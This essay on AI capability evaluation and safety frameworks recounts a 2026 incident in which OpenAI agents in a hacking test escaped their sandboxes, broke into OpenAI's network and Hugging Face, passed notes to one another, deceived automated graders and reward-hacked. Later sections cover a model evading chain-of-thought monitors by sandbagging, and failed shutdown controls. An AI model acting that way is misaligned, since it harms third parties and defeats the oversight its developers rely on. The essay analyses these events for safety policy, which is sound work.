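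Testers can also break a dangerous task into steps and test each one separately. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and a model succeeds at each one half the time. It would complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts, so 20 full trials would have a 53% chance of showing no success. Twenty trials of each step would show about ten successes per step, which is a clear warning. A later model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete the attack in 59% of attempts. Someone who tested only the whole attack might see this as a sudden jump from no ability, even though the success rate at each step had risen from 50% to 90%.

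A model's failure at a step is good evidence of safety only if the model can't cause harm without that step. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro treated stealth as necessary for severe harm, but its reviewers could point to a destructive software update that had needed no stealth. The model must also be unable to learn the missing skill from its prompt or get it from another program.

Sub-skill tests can give early warning of a dangerous ability if the sub-skills appear first. Barnett and Thiergart object that a sub-skill and the dangerous ability may appear together, for instance because one new training method improves both, or that the ability may follow before the next round of tests. At METR's current doubling time, time horizons would more than triple between rounds for a developer that tests every six months.

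## What happened when OpenAI's models exceeded the capability its safeguards allowed for?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped the isolated computers they were running on and broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm came from the test itself, which measured how well the models could hack but was safe only if they couldn't hack well enough to escape.

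An unreleased research model did most of the damage. It was similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the public evidence about its staff's decisions comes from these two documents.

### A hacking test that relied on isolation

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the safeguards that customers' versions have, including classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. Removing them was a good way to elicit the models' full capability, because with the classifiers on, a low score might have shown only that the classifiers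 worked.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the missing safeguards, its production instructions and software, could cut the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. Even that might not have prevented the breach. If one agent in ten attacked the infrastructure without these safeguards and one in a thousand did with them, 5,000 runs would still include about five attacks. In July the agents also shared what they found, so one agent's success could help many others.

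There was less reason to leave out monitoring, since a monitor that only observes does not lower a model's score. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

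The remaining safeguard was isolation, backed by ordinary network security alerts. Isolation is an enforced limit, like the governor on the locomotive, and it works only if it can contain the most capable model being tested. According to the technical report, the controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". So the strength of the isolation depended on an estimate of the models' hacking ability, and OpenAI was running the test to measure that ability.

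OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, indirectly acknowledged this problem in August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as wanting "to be extremely confident that we understand the range of capabilities" of future models. He was discussing Astra, a newer model that was not involved in the breach. OpenAI comes closer to an admission about July in the technical report, where it accepts that some controls needed strengthening "in light of the capabilities exhibited by the models involved".

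### From late May to 21 July

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed examples of both behaviours at about that time. OpenAI has not published what the team made of them, but the team may have taken them for ordinary cheating, which is common in training and usually fixed by OpenAI case by case. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told *TIME* that models had "broken out of sandboxes before" and that staff always tried to patch the holes. If earlier escapes had ended with a patch, another would not have seemed alarming.

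On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were exchanging messages and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but signs of hacking during a hacking test are easy to mistake for the test working as planned. Letting the run continue made sense only if the staff believed the activity would stay inside the test environment.

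The shared service failed late on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and started a rebuilt version. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

This restart is the clearest sign that OpenAI misjudged its models' limits. The agents had taken control by using a previously unknown flaw, which set a lower bound on their ability. Closing that route did not show whether they could find another. OpenAI's decision to resume implies that it believed they could not, or would not, although it has not explained its reasoning. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

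Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data had been affected. This suggests that the people asking did not suspect OpenAI's models. However, the evaluations had no chain-of-thought monitoring, so they had little information that would have made them suspicious.

OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, when a security tool flagged an unusual use of credentials inside its network. The alert came from separate activity, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the evaluations. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials, contacted Hugging Face and established that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, eight weeks after its own team had first seen agents on the internet.

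OpenAI reported that all work with the model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but staff found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

### A warning of more than a day

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the models wrote openly about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the automated graders.

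The estimate may still be too optimistic for future incidents. When OpenAI reviewed the old runs, it used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The improved monitor should do well on the incident OpenAI investigated, but may do worse on a new one. Forlini also notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real goals. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions there.

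An extra day would also have added little to the warnings OpenAI already had. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, and the first sighting more than six weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The new monitoring would have helped only if the alert had reached somebody willing to stop the run.

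### The August pause and the 30-minute rule

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety.

The breach was only one reason for the new safeguards, which OpenAI told reporters were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. The company also had early evidence that Astra might meet the highest cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

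The new rules require chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above uses tools. For Astra, they require it whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

If monitoring is required only above a certain capability level, the developer has to know how capable a model is before deciding whether to monitor it, but it learns this from evaluations. If the developer underestimates a model, the first tests could go unmonitored. OpenAI's technical report sets the goal of monitoring all work in which a model can use tools, which would avoid this problem.

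The rule for severe alerts is better designed. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the responders cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but under the new rule staff would have had to prove that the alarm was false to let it continue. During Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers had instead required proof of danger.

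Whether the two half-hours are short enough also depends on how fast a model can do damage. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first commands on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, so a response within an hour could have prevented much of the harm. A model that worked 20 times as fast would gain the same access in about 40 minutes, before the hour was up.

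### The September run that did not stop

OpenAI's new controls failed within five weeks of the announcement. On 20 September, an internal research model got past the internet restrictions on a training run and reached a public chatbot service, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that this time the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert reached staff at once, the delay was five times as long as the 30-minute rule allowed.

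OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Kahn (2026) observes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after July had not been enough. On 28 September, OpenAI also published early guidelines for safety cases covering frontier training.

The company then moved its frontier training offline and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, covers the resumption of frontier training and reports that these models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate, among other things. Using these models as attackers tests isolation much better than checking a list of known flaws, because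 the attacker is about as capable as the model the barriers have to contain. The test has to be repeated for each stronger model.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a halt mechanism for research jobs. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

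The 35 seconds start when a person or system orders the halt. If detection took 15 minutes and staff used their full half-hour to decide, the halt would take just over 1% of the total time. A working halt would have made a large difference in September, when the alert came quickly and the shutdown failed, but none on 27 June, because nobody gave an order.

### Training, security and escalation

OpenAI initially treated the breach mainly as a security problem but now puts more weight on misaligned training. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, published by OpenAI, attributes the breach to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". According to CyberScoop, the technical report concludes that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

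During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared data without permission, and training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it got into the program, copied it and received the reward.

The agents then faced problems in ExploitGym that may have had no solution. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the incident. Most agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but continued because they thought the grader would also check their method. It did not, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. A few agents read the notes and refused to take part.

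Misaligned training explains why the agents tried to break out, but not why they succeeded. A sound inability argument would have held despite the faults in their training.

Ordinary security lapses explain part of the models' success. The test computers had no direct internet access but could reach shared services that did, and OpenAI has accepted that this made its restriction insufficient. According to The Decoder, sources familiar with the company's training told Reuters that evaluations ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses the view that OpenAI simply botched its test environment, but argues that playing down the role of a misaligned AI misses the point.

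The evidence for poor escalation comes from OpenAI's own dates. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders handling the next incident still did not know this, and they approved the restart, or at least did not prevent it.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* summary of emails in which two employees told senior executives that new models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw the emails, but only the workers, who spoke anonymously, are cited for the claim that no extra security followed. If they are right, monitoring was lacking partly because OpenAI chose to accept a known risk.

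### Limits of the outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI describes their work as an assessment of model behaviour and alignment. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the technical findings, but as an adviser retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. When the reports came out, OpenAI was still reviewing its own decisions about the early warnings.

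That leaves a gap on the question of underestimated capability. An investigator can reconstruct what an agent did from its logs, but has to interview the on-call staff to learn why they let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from either models or employees. The complaint about employees matters more, because the accompanying summary quotes the models at length.

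OpenAI has since given outside evaluators more access. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### How much underestimated capability explains

Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led his organisation, Epoch AI, to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. Claude Mythos Preview had taken over AISI's small simulated company network in April, three months before the breach. To doubt its isolation, OpenAI only needed to apply what was already known about models' hacking ability to its own test computers.

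OpenAI underestimating its models is a good explanation for how it set up the tests. If it had expected them to find and use unknown flaws in a shared service, it would be unlikely to have relied so heavily on that service being secure. Underestimation is also the most natural explanation for the restart on 7 July, though by then evidence from OpenAI's own network contradicted its low estimate of the models.

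Underestimating the models explains much less of what happened in between. Staff could have underestimated them in May and still prevented the breach if a rule had required staff to stop the run on 27 June, or if the people who saw the message exchange had told those in charge of the July response about it. A better estimate would have helped only if it reached the people designing the tests.

By September, OpenAI had publicly called the July breach a warning shot and given Astra its highest cybersecurity rating. It may still have overestimated its new internet restrictions, but not knowing what its models could do does not explain why a run continued for two and a half hours after its monitors flagged it.

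## What do company frameworks and laws require when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out?

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to stop a hacking test without knowing how capable its agents were. A developer faces a similar choice before a release if its tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous. It can wait for proof of the danger or act once it can no longer rule the danger out.

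Large developers have safety policies built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's or regulator's rules require stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features these policies share, including an intention to test models without underestimating their abilities and conditions for halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

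Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model solves 46%, and its testers think better tools would add 5 to 15 percentage points, so its real ability is probably between 51% and 61%. The developer can release the model as it is if the policy covers only demonstrated capabilities, but has to add the safeguards if the policy also covers capabilities that testers cannot rule out.

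### Claude Opus 4 and the missing evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all of its released models were at ASL-2. To keep a new model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model was well below the ASL-3 thresholds. If the company was "unable to make the required showing", it had to treat the model as having crossed them.

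Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without having determined that the model needed them. The threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for earlier models but not for Opus 4, and it called the activation precautionary and provisional.

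In one test, Anthropic asked small groups of people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored about 63%, or 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered an increase of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of 5 times or more a significant additional risk, so Opus 4 passed if the result is taken at face value.

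But each average was uncertain by about 13 points. The model multiplied scores by more than 5 if the true figure for the internet-only group was 12%, and by less than 2 if it was 38%. The trial was too imprecise to show whether the model was acceptable or dangerous, and Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to exclude ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, had multiplied scores by about 1.7 and stayed at ASL-2.

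Anthropic added classifiers that block help with such weapons and tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. These safeguards were narrow enough that most users would notice little, which made it easier to adopt them while it was still uncertain whether the model had the dangerous capability.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. It drops the earlier promise to hold back more capable models whenever the required safeguards are not ready, and relies more on regular published reports about the overall risk from Anthropic's models. Readers of those reports can still ask whether Anthropic has ruled out a dangerous capability, but failing to rule one out no longer triggers a fixed consequence, as it did for Opus 4.

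### DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. DeepMind tests for them with "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below each level. The alert is meant to go off when a model is still safe but a later version might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

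In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. A rule that applied only at the critical level would not have required any response at that stage.

If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it builds before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. This holds only if progress between tests is smaller than the gap between the two thresholds. Suppose, using invented figures, that the critical level were a time horizon of 40 hours and DeepMind tested every three months. If time horizons doubled about every 210 days, as they have historically, the alert threshold would have to be 30 hours or below. At the current doubling time of about 110 days, it would have to be 22 hours or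 below, so a threshold set at 30 hours when progress was slower would now be too high.

Even an alert threshold of 22 hours allows only for average progress. Another jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, a factor of about 2.4 in two and a half months, would take a model from just under 22 hours to more than 50. The threshold also has to allow for tests that understate a model's horizon. If the real horizon were 1.5 times the measured one, the threshold would have to drop from 22 hours to 15.

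### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model creates a kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

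Under OpenAI's framework, a model counted as Critical in cybersecurity if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

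The framework is less definite about doubtful cases. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capabilities, and commits to accounting for this uncertainty. But if a model's scores stay below preset levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may conclude" that the model is neither High nor Critical. The group can also ask for deeper tests by experts, but the framework does not require it to treat the model as over the threshold when those tests are inconclusive.

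OpenAI has been more cautious in practice than this wording requires. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, describes how the company has treated models as having reached a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. OpenAI gives this as an example of a safety margin, but the description does not commit it to deciding the same way in future.

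### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI applied this approach to a Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal tests, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

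It was unclear whether the halt rule applied, because OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Someone who treated "cannot rule out" as equivalent to "Critical" could have expected a complete stop, at least until the company had set out what a Critical standard required.

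Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra did meet the threshold. Experts had set the model to work on a hardened browser, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account. In a separate test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two others that nobody had reported.

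These are strong demonstrations, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the public account of the expert tests describes only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge how the results applied to systems it had not tried. The AI Security Institute's later results, in which Astra took over a hardened simulated network, support that judgement.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. By then the company's safety argument rested on safeguards. In a simulated test that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In its account of the decision, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards must cover both malicious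 users and unauthorised actions by the model, but it set no figure for how well they must work.

### Where the rewrite stands

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, and that it would revise the document to cover training as well as deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought a policy largely dating from December 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building.

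Two features of the old framework explain the rewrite. It ties most safeguards to deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test. It also bases protections on a model's measured capability, but OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company had underestimated the model that escaped.

No replacement appears to have come out by early December. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

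OpenAI's November account of its practices went further. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, which the 2025 framework only partly did. But an account of current practice is easier to change than a framework with stated thresholds, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's decisions against a standard they haven't seen.

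Who does this work at OpenAI is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter requires developers who sign it to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to account for uncertain tests by including a safety margin when they compare a model with that level.

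The margin has to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", "under-elicitation of model evaluations", and the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards. The first two are the main ways in which a model can turn out to be more capable than its test results indicate. However, the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no method for calculating it. Aircraft designers are given the factor of 1.5, whereas an AI developer has to propose a margin and defend it to the European Commission's AI Office.

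OpenAI applies these duties in its Frontier Governance Framework by documenting, for each model, why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. These conditions are close to what safety engineers call defeaters. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company also commits to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. Revising after such changes matters more than the six-month schedule, because a model can improve a great deal within six months.

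California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment.

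The California act sets no threshold or margin of its own, but it lets the state penalise a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its published framework. Companies therefore have a reason to word their frameworks carefully. OpenAI's halt rule for Critical models is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its document under the act. The halt rule is therefore outside the document that the state can most directly enforce.

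The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The legal document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at harm to thousands of people. Their top levels for cyberattacks still use nearly identical wording.

### The model that scored 46%

The rules lead to different results for the model that solved 46% of the hacking tasks when the threshold was 50%.

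| Rule | Does the developer have to act? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy in May 2025 | Yes, unless it can show that the model is well below 50%. |
| DeepMind's framework | Yes, if the alert threshold is at 46% or lower. It would have to prepare safeguards and test again soon. |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not necessarily. Its advisory group may accept the score or ask for more tests. |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Probably, judging by the company's past decisions. |
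| EU code of practice | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable once the margin allows for the missing 5 to 15 points. |
| California's act | Only if the developer's own framework requires it. It has to publish a summary of its assessment either way. |

Unlike the company policies, the EU code sets a limit on risk rather than on ability. A developer could accept that the model's real score is 61% and still release it if safeguards brought the remaining risk within that limit.

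Where a policy places its threshold can matter as much as who has the burden of proof. Suppose testers believe a model could score at most 15 points higher than it did in testing. A rule that acts when they cannot rule out a score of 50% will then catch the same models as a rule that acts when a model scores 35% in testing. An alert threshold is a rule of the second kind. Staff can apply it without arguing about each result, but the 15-point gap is an estimate, and somebody has to lower the 35% threshold when better tools make the gap larger.

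### Is precaution too expensive?

Critics can object that acting on doubt spends money and delays research over a danger that may not exist. OpenAI says the changes after July caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many of its research jobs were still on hold on 18 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the extra computing needed for monitoring will reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build such models.

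Restricting a model's cyber capabilities can hinder people trying to prevent attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI also warned users that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security.

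A test that is too short, too easy or too noisy can rule out little, so a developer that relies on such tests will keep adding safeguards to harmless models. In Anthropic's trial, larger groups might have settled whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

The best argument for requiring precautions before a danger is demonstrated is that developers can improve the tests, and this rule gives them a reason to. A developer that must act whenever it can't exclude a danger can save money by producing better evidence, whereas one that must act only after a danger is demonstrated can save money by keeping its tests weak. Precautions are also easier to reverse than the harm they are meant to prevent. Anthropic could have returned Opus 4 to ASL-2 after further study, but nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once they have spread.

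Astra supports the case for precaution, because the August suspicion proved correct within a month, which OpenAI had spent strengthening its controls. But one correct suspicion is weak evidence of how often such suspicions are wrong.

Tests cannot prove an upper bound on a model's capabilities, so a literal reading of "cannot rule out" would cover every model, including GPT-2. Developers therefore have to decide how much doubt is enough to require safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million, and releasing a model that is over the threshold without them would cause $5 billion of harm on average. If the safeguards prevented all of that harm, they would be worth having whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeded 2%. The chance is far higher than that for the model that scored 46%. OpenAI's governance framework gives no such figure and relies on "a holistic judgment",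 which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is too cautious or not cautious enough.

Capabilities are also becoming harder to rule out because some models can sandbag, or deliberately do badly in evaluations, and longer tests won't fix this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do this unprompted. For models that can sandbag, the Preparedness Framework calls for elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or for "a conservative upper bound" on the results. A developer that uses the upper bound will be able to clear fewer models.

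A rule that applies to nearly every new model puts pressure on the developer to weaken the measures it triggers, which the developer can do while keeping the test itself strict. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to hold models back. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the competitor.

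## How can an AI safety case be built to withstand a broken capability limit?

Company policies and laws mostly leave developers to decide what to do when tests cannot rule out a danger. Developers can settle part of this beforehand by writing a safety case that assumes the capability limit may be wrong.

Suppose a developer judges that a model could cause serious harm once its time horizon reaches 40 hours. Its newest model measures 10 hours. The safety case covers this model and any successors the developer trains while the case is valid. (The figures are invented.)

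### Putting the limits in writing

Britain's nuclear regulator and the Ariane 5 inquiry both wanted engineers to declare every limit that safety depends on. AI developers already declare the level at which harm becomes possible when they set capability thresholds. The safety argument also depends on the claim that no model covered by the case can reach the threshold, which is often worded less carefully.

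In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer added words they thought were missing from five companies' policies. For example, they changed Google DeepMind's wording about models "reaching" a critical level to models "assessed as" reaching one. The same edit would change "the model has a 10-hour horizon" to "the longest horizon we have measured is 10 hours", which would lead a reviewer to ask how hard the testers tried.

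It also helps to record what kind of limit each one is. The measured 10 hours is an observed limit. A forecast that no successor will reach 40 hours before a certain date is a derived limit, but a weak one because it extends a trend that no theory explains. Running the model only on computers with no internet connection is an enforced limit. The developer should support the measurement with harder tests, the forecast with a record of how earlier forecasts turned out, and the isolation with attempts to break out.

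In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly list constraint-based and capability-based claims as different types, though they expect real safety cases to mix them.

### How long a fourfold margin lasts

Going from 10 hours to 40 takes two doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, a successor on trend would reach the limit in 7.2 months. But if better elicitation could double the model's measured horizon, its real horizon is already 20 hours, and the developer has only 3.6 months. In general:

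months left = 3.6 × log₂(*H* / (*m* × *e*))

Here *H* is the horizon at which harm becomes possible, *m* is the measured horizon, and *e* is the allowance for elicitation.

The time could be even shorter. If harm is possible at 30 hours instead of 40, it falls from 3.6 months to 2.1. If the measurement is too low by a factor of 2.3, which one re-analysis of METR's data found plausible, the real horizon is 46 hours, so the model has already passed the limit.

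The 40-hour figure also needs a success rate, because a model with a 20-hour horizon will still complete some 40-hour tasks. If it completed one in four, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success.

A sudden jump is worse than any of these. If the next model arrived seven months ahead of trend, with a horizon almost four times as long as expected, it would use up the 3.6 months nearly twice over. Even if the tests had missed nothing, only six days of the original 7.2 months would remain. A smaller jump, like the one from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, would also use up the 3.6 months.

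Widening the margin is impractical for the most capable models. For the safety case to withstand a seven-month jump and still remain valid for six months, with the same allowance for elicitation, the model's measured horizon could be no more than about 1.6 hours. The best public models exceeded that in 2025.

The case should therefore expire within 3.6 months. If testing and review take a month, the developer has to start on the next version after 2.6 months. Clymer and colleagues proposed a "deployment window", a set period to which a safety case applies. Feakins and colleagues object that this separates the decision to release a model from earlier decisions about how to train it. In this example, the first model to pass 40 hours would do so during training, so the expiry date has to apply to training as well.

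Clymer and colleagues also suggested turning safety arguments into hard standards, but Feakins and colleagues think this would make the arguments too rigid. This developer's case supports their concern, because a standard window based on the historical doubling time of 210 days would have given it almost seven months.

### What should end the case early

An expiry date is based on average progress, so the case also needs a list of observations that would immediately invalidate it, similar to the safety performance indicators used for driverless cars.

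The case ends, whatever the date, if any model has a measured horizon of 20 hours, because the allowance for elicitation doubles that to 40. A model on trend would measure about 14 hours halfway through the 3.6 months, so a higher result at that point would mean the expiry date is too late. The developer should also end the case if anyone more than doubles the model's measured horizon with better prompts or tools, because the allowance was then too small.

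The break-in at OpenAI suggests a trigger for replacing a safety argument that relies on enforced limits. Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for the test environment that named an unexplained takeover of an internal service, like the one on 5 July 2026, as proof that isolation had failed. Staff would then have had to replace the argument, as well as close the routes they knew about, before restarting the evaluations.

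Triggers based on test results work only after someone runs the test. A model that arrives seven months ahead of trend may use tools in training for weeks before anyone measures its horizon. The safety case therefore needs an argument that still holds during those weeks.

### An argument that survives the limit

A safety case's authors can check whether it has an argument that holds even if the capability limit is broken by assuming that the model's time horizon is 100 hours and striking out every step that no longer follows. Nuclear stress tests use the same method, starting from the assumption that back-up power has failed.

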